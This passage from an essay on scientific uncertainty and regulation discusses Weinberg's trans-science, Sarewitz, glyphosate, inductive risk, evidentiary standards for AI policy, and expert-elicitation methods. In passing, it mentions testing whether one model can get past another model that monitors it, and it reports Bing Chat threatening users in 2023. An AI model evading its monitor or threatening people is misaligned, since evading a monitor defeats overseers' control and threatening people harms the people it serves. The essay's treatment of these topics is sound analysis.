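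In his dispute with Yampolskiy, LeCun forecasts gradual progress. Nobody can confirm this yet, but each new generation of models adds evidence for or against it. LeCun also suggests using well-behaved AI systems against rogue ones. Researchers can already test a small version of this idea by having one model try to get past another that monitors it in a sealed environment. Applying the result to much more capable systems requires assuming that it still holds for them, and researchers could check that assumption by seeing whether each generation's results held for the next.

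Yampolskiy's premise that there would be no second chance is harder to test. Even if people recover from many smaller accidents, only the worst accident would directly test whether they could recover from it. Similarly, evidence about the most capable systems becomes available only once somebody has built them.

Other parts belong to Weinberg's remaining categories. Whether a government would shut down a profitable system after a warning could depend on a few individuals, whose behavior is about as hard to predict as Khrushchev's was. How large a chance of extinction to accept for the benefits of AI is a question of value.

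Dividing the question up like this resembles the engineers' method for reactors, and Weinberg's objection to that method applies here too, because nobody can prove that the list of routes to disaster is complete. Testing the parts can give people good reason to raise or lower their estimates, but it cannot turn an estimate into a measured rate. The reliability of experts' estimates is a separate problem.

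### Sarewitz and the excess of objectivity

Weinberg assumed that when science can answer a question, the answer helps end the argument. Sarewitz thinks the science often makes the argument worse. He argues that complicated subjects have an "excess of objectivity", meaning so many sound findings that each side can build a legitimate case from its own selection. Everyone has to select because nobody can combine all the facts into one complete picture.

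In one of his cases, oceanographers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography planned to track the ocean's temperature by timing sound waves over long distances, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature. The experiment's promoters said it could settle whether, and how fast, the planet was warming. Biologists and environmentalists feared that the noise would harm whales and other marine mammals. The National Research Council studied the question to resolve the dispute, but it could neither confirm that the experiment would do harm nor entirely rule it out. The oceanographers read the report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists read it as proof that they had been right to object.

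Both groups could have accepted that the council had shown neither harm nor safety, but they disagreed about what to do next. Sarewitz slightly overstates the case when he says their positions were impossible to reconcile because each group was responding to a different problem. A study that found clear injuries to whales, or showed that any harm must be small, would have left one side with a much weaker case.

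Another case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste. For over a decade, researchers for the Department of Energy estimated that water flowed through the rock at 0.1 to 1 millimeter a year, slow enough to meet safety standards. Then, under outside pressure, the department dug a tunnel and found traces of nuclear weapons tests in rock 300 meters down. Some water had therefore reached that depth in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts later estimated the flow at 1 to 30 millimeters a year.

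As Sarewitz says, this research increased uncertainty. But if the traces were real, it also corrected a figure that was too low and that suited the department. Later attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results, so the correction remained in doubt.

Sarewitz concludes that people should argue about values first, through politics, then decide what research would serve their chosen goals. Half playfully, he suggests a "quiet period" for scientific debate when a controversy is stuck. Anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum during that time would also have to state their relevant values and private interests.

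His best evidence for this is the argument over genetically modified food. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict it only on the basis of scientific risk assessments. In many European countries, though, most people surveyed said they would not buy it even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper. They distrusted the companies' motives and worried about what would happen to farming. An official debate confined to risk excluded those objections.

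Putting values first is not always possible. Lind and Rao cannot weigh protection for small firms against break-ins at hospitals without a rough idea of how much of each to expect. Sarewitz himself accepts that some controversies, including climate change, exist only because scientists discovered the problem. A quiet period could also help whichever side gains from delay.

### Critics, and cases where a controversy narrowed

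Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in their *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, object instead that Sarewitz's quiet period separates facts from values again, even though he had argued that scientific disciplines carry values with them. They would prefer scientists and the people who use their results to discuss openly how provisional scientific advice is and how much it depends on its social setting.

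Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, agree that nobody can separate facts and values cleanly, but doubt that saying so helps much. Most natural scientists have neither the time nor the incentive to discuss it. In their view, political action comes when one side gains enough power to impose its agenda, or when somebody finds an option that both sides prefer to continued conflict. This is a good practical answer, but it does not resolve the logical objection, although a rough line between facts and values can still be useful.

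Yucca Mountain fits their account of power. In 2002, Congress and President Bush allowed the project to apply for a license even though uncertainty about the site had grown. Sarewitz did not expect the decision to end the controversy.

The most obvious case of science helping to settle a controversy is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. In a footnote, Sarewitz credits the outcome to several trends that reinforced each other. Scientists had traced most of the damage to a single group of chemicals, CFCs, which made the problem unusually simple. But governments were already receptive to cutting CFCs before researchers had answered the main scientific questions, and DuPont had invented substitutes, so business interests came to favor the treaty too. His explanation seems fair, though without the research nobody would have had a reason to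 replace CFCs.

Weinberg's own dispute, over the effects of low doses of radiation, narrowed without anyone running the mouse experiment. The original American rules allowed people near a nuclear installation an average dose of up to 170 millirems a year. Engineers then learned to build reactors that exposed people to a hundredth of that or less, and regulators began lowering the limit to match. The effect of 170 millirems was as uncertain as before, but it mattered much less because reactors no longer needed to expose people to that much.

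In both cases an affordable alternative did much to settle the dispute, as Sarewitz and Pielke would expect. Evidence alone can still settle part of a dispute, as it did with the conflicting test scores for Mythos Preview.

### Eyal on means and ends

Officials often have to act before anyone finds such an alternative. Weinberg later called this the regulator's dilemma in *Science and Its Limits*. The law may require a regulator to set a limit on a pollutant even when science cannot establish how much harm a low dose does.

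In *Trans-science as a vocation*, Eyal (2019) argues that expertise exists largely to fill this gap. He compares it to the middle lane of a highway. Politics is in the fast lane because it must reach decisions, and research is in the slow lane because scientists can always reopen a question. Experts in the middle lane produce thresholds, safety limits and acceptable risk levels, which are firm enough to act on but open to later revision. Such figures inevitably mix means with ends, because setting them requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

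For example, the formula behind the bound of one in a million is mathematics, but somebody has to choose one in a million as the target and 95 percent as the confidence level. At 99 percent, the same target would take 4.6 million clean trials. Which level is right depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

Eyal rejects Weinberg's advice that experts should mark where science ends and leave the rest to public debate. Deciding where science ends is itself a trans-scientific question. Tobacco companies and opponents of climate policy have also used the limits of science as an excuse for delay. Eyal thinks experts should admit their uncertainty and give their judgment anyway.

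The limits of science can serve as an excuse, but experts can often separate the means from the ends in a figure that mixes them. They can report how many trials each target and confidence level would need, and leave the choice of target and confidence level to whoever has the authority to make it.

This is harder when the mixing happened earlier, in the wording of the question. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Health formally puts questions to an independent Health Council, but the council's staff first work out the wording with ministry officials. This prevents misunderstandings and keeps arguments out of public view. An adjudicator who receives a question like that should ask who wrote it and which other versions they considered.

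## Value choices inside scientific findings

Regulators who must decide before the evidence is complete need a rule about what to assume. Filling gaps in the evidence this way is part of *regulatory science*, the research and expert assessment used to support rules, permits and other official decisions. The assumptions can matter as much as the measurements, and each one makes some kinds of mistake more likely than others.

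### Default assumptions

In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council tried to organize these assumptions in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report separated estimating how much harm a substance does (*risk assessment*) from deciding what to do about it in light of costs and politics (*risk management*). Assessors first ask whether the substance can cause the harm, then how the harm changes with dose and how much of the substance people encounter. They combine the answers into an estimate of risk.

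The committee listed dozens of points at which the evidence does not settle the question and assessors must choose among plausible inferences, and it accepted that policy affects those choices. It wanted agencies to write guidelines in advance so that nobody could pick an assumption to get the result they wanted in a particular case. An assumption set this way is called a *default assumption*. Two common American defaults are that a substance that causes cancer in animals can cause it in people, and that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold.

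Suppose a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gives tumors to an extra 10 percent of rats, and people get 0.01 milligrams per kilogram from their water. Under the proportional default, their lifetime risk is one in 100,000, or 100 cancers among 10 million people. If the chemical is harmless below 1 milligram per kilogram, it will cause none. The experiment can't show which assumption is right, for the same reason that Weinberg's mouse experiment was impractical.

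Evidence can override a default. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that certain kidney tumors in male rats do not indicate a danger to people, because the tumors depend on a protein that people barely produce. Until someone showed this, the tumors counted as evidence against any chemical that caused them. A default therefore puts the burden of proof on one side, here on whoever wants to sell the chemical.

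In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff found that American agencies and their scientific advisers negotiate where science ends and policy begins. In air pollution reviews, for example, EPA staff summarized the research, and outside advisers sent the draft back for changes until they were willing to sign a letter approving it. Jasanoff thought this bargaining often produced more durable decisions than insisting on separating science from policy strictly. Even if she is right, outsiders who see only the approved document cannot tell which statements the two groups bargained over.

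### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, is the most widely used pesticide in the world. In 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". People usually attribute the disagreement to the difference between hazard and risk, the studies each agency counted, or the difference between pure glyphosate and the products that contain it.

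A *hazard* is something that can cause harm under some conditions, while *risk* is the chance of harm at the exposures people actually have. The distinction resembles the one between what an AI system can do and how often it causes harm. IARC assesses hazards, so it puts processed meat in the same top group as tobacco smoking because the evidence that each can cause cancer is strong, even though smoking kills far more people. A pesticide regulator also has to consider doses, so it could accept that glyphosate is a hazard and still allow farmers to use it.

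But EPA did not accept that. Its finding, "not likely to be carcinogenic," mainly answers the hazard question, and it conflicts with IARC's. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, concluded that the agencies' different mandates were not a main reason for the split. One co-author, Kurt Straif, headed IARC's classification program in 2015, so this is partly one side's account. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a review that sets out the European Union's assessment, lists the agencies' overall aims among the main factors. Even so, different aims better explain why two agencies might give different advice than why they disagree about whether a substance can cause cancer.

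### Which studies counted

The EU regulators, who also cleared glyphosate, had the same human studies as IARC. IARC found limited evidence of cancer in them, while the regulators thought the associations too weak and contradictory to count as even limited evidence. The two bodies' animal evidence differed more. IARC uses only public data, so for industry experiments it relied on summaries by EPA and a United Nations panel. The EU regulators had the companies' full reports, which covered more mice and rats. Most results were negative, and the regulators discounted the positive ones as inconsistent and limited to very high doses.

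Chartres and colleagues object to how the regulators analyzed those experiments. A *trend test* checks whether tumors become more common as the dose rises, and a *pairwise test* compares one dosed group with undosed animals. Under EPA's own guidelines, a significant result in either test is "sufficient to reject the hypothesis that chance accounts for the result". Yet EPA and its European counterpart cited the lack of significant pairwise results as a reason to discard positive trends. In 2022, a US appeals court threw out EPA's conclusion, partly because it judged that the agency had departed from its guidelines.

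Suppose two independent tests each have a 60 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Requiring both to be positive would detect 36 percent of real effects, with a false alarm rate of 0.25 percent. Accepting either would detect 84 percent, with a false alarm rate of almost 10 percent. In practice the tests use the same animals, so the differences would be smaller, but the stricter rule would still miss more real effects and produce fewer false alarms, so neither rule is simply more scientific.

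The agencies also weighed different studies of *genotoxicity*, or damage to genetic material. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) examined the tests each agency cited. The campaign site GMWatch reports that 95 of EPA's 151 tests came from industry, and only one of those 95 was positive. IARC cited only public sources. According to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, regulators give little weight to studies that do not follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules meant to make testing consistent. This tends to exclude academic research.

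Both ways of choosing studies can mislead. Companies benefit from negative results, and outsiders cannot check an unpublished report. But journals tend to prefer positive findings, so an agency that reads only published work may see too many of them. Benbrook has also been a paid expert witness for people suing over Roundup. Others can check the count, but his interpretation of it deserves the same scrutiny as a company's.

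### The ingredient and the product

Farmers spray glyphosate mixed with other chemicals, which in some products include POEA, a soap-like surfactant that helps the weedkiller get into leaves. *Glyphosate Use, Toxicity and Occurrence in Food* describes a 2019 review that found genotoxic effects from glyphosate-based weedkillers, but notes that POEA may be responsible. *Genotoxic activity of glyphosate and co-formulants in glyphosate-based herbicides* cites a comparison in which Roundup increased a sign of genetic damage in human white blood cells even at low concentrations.

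The two agencies may therefore have had different people in mind. FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate* quotes a journal editorial saying that one agency focused on pure glyphosate, which the public mainly gets as residue in food, and the other on workers' exposure to the whole product. On the seven-line form, the agencies' entries for both system and population would differ. Chartres and colleagues reject this as a main explanation too. They have a point about the tumors, because the long-term animal studies the agencies disagreed about mostly tested glyphosate itself. The difference in focus is more likely to explain some of the disagreement about genotoxicity.

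Even if both agencies assessed the same substance at the same doses from the same studies, they could still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

Researchers were still divided over glyphosate in December 2026, according to PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026). In November, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had released three preliminary analyses linking it to cancer, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Neeley (2026) reports in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that EPA expects to finish an updated risk assessment early in 2027, and that in September it agreed with the health department to broaden the information used in it.

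In June, the Supreme Court sided with Roundup's maker and blocked thousands of lawsuits that accused the company of failing to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb (2026), in *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). Like the decision on the Florida count, the ruling settled a legal question but did not resolve the factual one.

### Inductive risk

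The choice between statistical tests involves *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

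Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that value choices begin long before a scientist reaches a conclusion. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups reexamined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A reviewer who counts doubtful slides as tumors risks overstating dioxin's danger, which could lead to needless regulation, while one who counts them as healthy risks understating it. Maine weakened its water-quality standards because one industry-sponsored review found fewer cancers.

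People who review records of AI behavior also find cases where a model may or may not have broken a rule, and their count of violations depends partly on how they treat those cases.

In *The Rightful Place of Science* (2021), Douglas holds that values may help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but may not count as evidence. In her view, a claim about how the world ought to be cannot by itself support a claim about how it is. A researcher who wants to protect rivers could demand very strong evidence before calling dioxin harmless, but could not report tumors on a slide that shows none.

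### How sure is sure enough

A short calculation shows how the costs of error set the standard of evidence. Suppose a regulator must either release a system or delay it. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system is unsafe. Let *H* be the cost of wrongly releasing an unsafe system and *D* the cost of wrongly delaying a safe one, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. The expected cost of release is *pH*, and the expected cost of delay is (1 − *p*)*D*. Release has the lower expected cost when

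pH < (1 − p)D.

Adding *pD* to both sides gives p(D + H) < D, so

p < D/(D + H).

If a wrongful release and a wrongful delay are equally bad, the regulator should release the system when the probability that it is unsafe is below 50 percent. If a wrongful release is 9 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the limit drops to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit drops to 1 percent.

Suppose two laboratories both estimate a 5 percent chance that a system is unsafe. If one accepts a chance of up to 10 percent and the other up to 1 percent, the first will report that the system is safe and the second that it is not. A reader who saw only their verdicts would think the laboratories had found different facts.

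The confidence someone requires before acting also implies how bad they consider each kind of error. Someone who will not delay a system until they are 95 percent sure it is unsafe treats a wrongful delay as 19 times as bad as a wrongful release. Someone who will not release it until they are 95 percent sure it is safe makes the opposite judgment, though both may say they are simply waiting for good evidence.

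The rule may undervalue delay if researchers use the time to learn something, and it leaves out the possibility that releasing a system to a few users first would reduce *H*. For a possible catastrophe, people's estimates of *H* may differ a thousandfold, which changes the limit by almost as much. The probability *p* that the system is unsafe also differs from a significance level, which is how often a test raises a false alarm when there is no effect.

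### Can scientists just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report the probability that a hypothesis is true and let other people compare it with their own thresholds. This lets one finding serve several decisions. A doctor and a vet may need different levels of certainty that a batch of vaccine contains no live virus, so a single verdict of "safe" would not suit both.

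Rudner had already pointed out, and Douglas repeats, that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent still has to decide that 5 percent is accurate enough. That decision is also a value judgment, but it is harder to see. Douglas adds that researchers cannot carry a precise error rate through their calculations if they don't have one. For example, studies of the causes of cancer often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable.

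Jeffrey's supporters can reply that holding a 5 percent degree of belief is different from accepting the hypothesis that 5 percent is the correct probability. This reply answers the logical objection fairly well, but it does not help a researcher who has to label an ambiguous slide before calculating anything.

Gregor Betz proposed in 2013 that scientists hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them, for example by reporting "between 1 and 20 percent" where the evidence does not support "5 percent". Betz and other defenders of value-free science want people with different politics to be able to rely on the same findings. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, answer that choosing how wide a range to report, or when to withhold judgment, still involves values. They regard the value-free ideal as untenable and say this view is now widely accepted,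 though several philosophers have recently tried to revive the ideal in some form.

Douglas is right that hedging cannot remove every value choice, but it can make many of them matter less. The pathologists could have counted tumors twice, with and without the doubtful slides. If both counts led to the same water standard, the choice would not matter, and if they didn't, officials could see how the standard depended on it. Researchers can't do this for every choice in a study, so they would still have to judge which ones are worth checking.

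A finding can also involve a great deal of judgment, little of it ethical. Mills, in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, describes a physicist deciding whether an instrument is reliable enough for a new experiment. That decision takes experience but need not require any view about what is good for society.

Reporting probabilities also doesn't remove values from the words in the hypothesis. Elliott and Richards give "well-being" as an example of a partly ethical concept, and "unsafe" is another.

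### The burden of proof in AI policy

AI regulators face this problem without decades of agreed defaults. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The group has since said that evidence should be credible, useful for a decision and focused on marginal risk. Where evidence is missing, they want governments to help produce it by encouraging tests before release, requiring disclosure, monitoring harms and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledge that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation.

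Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that a high standard of evidence will prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to meet it. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a good record can hide a serious danger. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in nine trials rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above about 28 percent.

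Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not list company affiliations held by five of its 17 signatories. This is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues mainly propose setting different standards for two kinds of regulation. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. *Process regulation* governs how they work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or pay for independent risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which cost less and produce evidence.

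The formula supports them up to a point. A regulator should adopt a rule when *p*, the chance that the system is unsafe, is above C/(C + B), where *C* is the cost of the rule if the system is safe and *B* is the harm it would prevent if the system is unsafe. If registration would prevent harm worth 999 times its cost, any chance of danger above 0.1 percent justifies it. A ban that would prevent harm worth only 4 times its cost would need a chance above 20 percent.

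But a register prevents harm only if officials use what they learn from it. If nobody reads the forms, *B* is zero and no level of danger justifies the paperwork. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible. That is plausible for a short form but less obvious for all 15 of their proposed measures together, which include independent assessments and regular monitoring reports. They reply that leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome of these measures.

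A regulator who permits a system is acting as if *p* were below the limit, whether or not they write down a number. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a regulator still has to decide whether to permit the system.

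Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* similarly warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Neither warning establishes how much evidence is enough to justify acting. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations and note that setting an acceptable level of risk remains difficult.

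| | Enough for rules that gather evidence | Enough for rules that restrict AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani's group | Gaps in what the public and governments know, if the burden is proportionate | Credible evidence of a risk, preferably of marginal risk |
| Casper and colleagues | Uncertainty about the risks, without proof of harm | A careful comparison of costs and benefits |
| Bengio and colleagues | No stated standard | No stated standard |

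The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want more disclosure and outside testing now. They differ more over restrictive rules when the evidence is incomplete, and neither gives a number for how strong the evidence must be.

Disputants can agree on defaults before the results arrive, as the 1983 committee recommended. Some AI companies already do this with "if-then commitments", which specify what a developer will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. For that danger, at least, the companies put the burden on showing that a model was safe. But they chose the thresholds themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way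 to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

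## Turning expert judgment into probabilities

A regulator can use the threshold for releasing an AI system only with an estimate of *p*, the probability that the system is unsafe. If nobody can estimate *p* by counting failures, the estimate has to come from people's judgment. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way to get such judgments as numbers with stated uncertainty. The numbers depend heavily on how the organizers word the question, what the experts see of each other's answers, and how the answers are combined.

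### Writing a question that has an answer

Suppose the company in the invented software case asks 20 experts how likely its model is to "cause serious attacks on hospitals". Their answers could range from 5 to 95 percent even if they all expected the same events, because, like Rao and Lind, they might mean different things by an attack. Decision analysts test whether a question is clear by asking if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without needing it explained.

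A question that passes might be, "If the company releases the model to the public on March 1, 2027, how many American hospitals will report in the following 12 months a break-in that exposed at least 500 patients' records?" This specifies an outcome, a population, a period and a condition. The answer can be checked because hospitals must report breaches of that size to the federal government, which publishes them. The organizers should then ask the same question assuming no release, since the difference between the two answers is the marginal risk.

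They should also ask for a range. An expert who gives 40, 60 and 110 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 40, an even chance that it is below 60, and a 5% chance that it is above 110.

Experienced forecasters pay close attention to wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he answered questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute's monthly survey. With a badly defined question, he said, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Before estimating what share of ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide, he checked whether the engineering body that defines "Level 4" autonomy might change the definition.

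Wording also matters when reporting the result. The panel asked its members what share of them would say, in 2030, that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and the institute changed the wording after critics objected in a discussion of its post *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two claims are very different, because someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" sees no chance that most of the panel will.

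### Four ways to run a panel

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", came largely from ecology and biosecurity. The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed the classical model, which risk analysts have applied to nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

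| | What experts do | What they see of each other | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer questionnaires over several rounds, with reasons | Anonymous answers and comments from the round before | Organizers take the mean or median of the final answers |
| IDEA | Estimate privately, discuss, then estimate privately again | Everyone's first estimates, then an open discussion | Organizers average the second estimates, usually with equal weights |
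| SHELF | Estimate privately, then join a workshop with a facilitator | Each other's estimates and reasoning | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | Answer test questions as well as the real ones | Usually no one else's answers | Organizers weight each expert by performance on the test questions |

Delphi's anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the others, but it also prevents experts from questioning each other directly. In a discussion, two experts can discover within minutes that they have been counting different events, but confident speakers have more influence. IDEA allows discussion but keeps the final estimates private to limit that influence.

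In SHELF, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion, so nobody has to give up their own view. But a single agreed distribution can hide disagreement. If half the experts say 1 percent and the other half say 40 percent, a compromise of 15 percent matches no one's opinion. Whichever method an adjudicator uses, the individual answers are worth publishing too.

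### Cooke's test questions

In Cooke's model, the organizers ask the experts roughly ten questions from their own field. The organizers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answer has a 5% chance of falling in each outer interval and a 45% chance for each inner one.

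Let *pᵢ* be those expected shares and *sᵢ* the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval. The method measures the gap between them as

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

For a perfectly calibrated expert answering *N* questions, 2*N* × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least as large as the one observed by chance, so a higher score is better.

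Suppose one expert's ten answers fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the intervals. Then

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444.

Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the calibration score is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer interval.

For a second expert, the answers fall 4, 1, 1, 4. Here I = 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45) = 1.363, and multiplying by 20 gives 27.25. The score is about 0.000005. This expert's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten answers but contained only two.

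Experts could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an *information score*. It measures how much an expert's distribution differs from one spread evenly over the plausible values. For a quantity between 0 and 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 50 and 95 scores zero. Values of 20, 40 and 60 score 0.56, and values of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76. The method averages this score over the questions.

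An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. If the first expert has an information score of 0.56 and the second 1.76, their weights before any cutoff are 0.46 and 0.000009. The first expert counts about 50,000 times as much, despite being less precise. The organizers then use the weights to average the experts' distributions for the real question.

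These large differences in weight depend on very few answers. If one of the first expert's answers had fallen below the 5% quantile instead of in an inner interval, making the counts 2, 3, 4 and 1, the calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

The best evidence for weighting experts by performance is *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which calculated weights from 80 percent of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Their advantage came from precision. Their information score was about double that of equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. Someone who cares more about calibration than precision could reasonably prefer equal weights. An earlier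 check by Robert Clemen (2008) found no reliable advantage for performance weights on new questions.

The method also assumes that people who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones. That is plausible if both are about the same volcano, but much less certain if the test questions are about next year's AI benchmarks and the real ones are about human extinction.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

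*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They then saw the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

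In a business-as-usual scenario, where companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12 percent, and five risks stayed above 10 percent.

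The count of 18 is uncertain. The average for false information, for example, was 12.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 8.9 to 18.1, so it could easily have fallen below 10 percent. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent. Some participants had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. They also warn against combining the 18 probabilities to conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts about them jointly.

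### A million deaths or $100 billion

A larger problem is that "catastrophic" covers harms of very different severity. The study's scale covers ten kinds of harm, and its top level includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If a million deaths and a $100 billion loss are equally bad, preventing one death is worth $100,000. US agencies typically value it at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least 100 times as bad as the financial loss.

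Some experts rated harms at the top level because of financial losses alone. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the harm would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for society overall. Another used a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and wrote that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed it. Anyone who reads the scale that way should put the probability of catastrophe from scams close to 100 percent.

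An average cannot show how many experts based their answers on financial losses rather than deaths. If ten of 100 experts say 100 percent because of financial losses and the other 90 say zero, the mean is 10 percent, the same as if all 100 thought there was a one in ten chance of mass death. The baseline was also unclear. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would happen without it.

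Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm on each level may not be equivalent. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. This left no level for losses between those amounts. Wanting one scale for very different risks was reasonable, but using one means that the study cannot support the claim that experts see a 10 percent chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks. It does support the weaker claim that these experts think very large harm of some kind is a serious possibility. Asking about deaths and money separately, with a stated baseline, would have avoided much of the confusion.

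### Can short-term accuracy settle long-term disputes?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked directly about extinction. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they made forecasts alone, discussed them with people of their own type, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. In the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. In a later project with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider gap for existential catastrophe, 20 percent against 0.12 percent.

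One way to choose between the groups would be to compare their accuracy on forecasts that have already come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does this for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

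Experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did, though neither group did well. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

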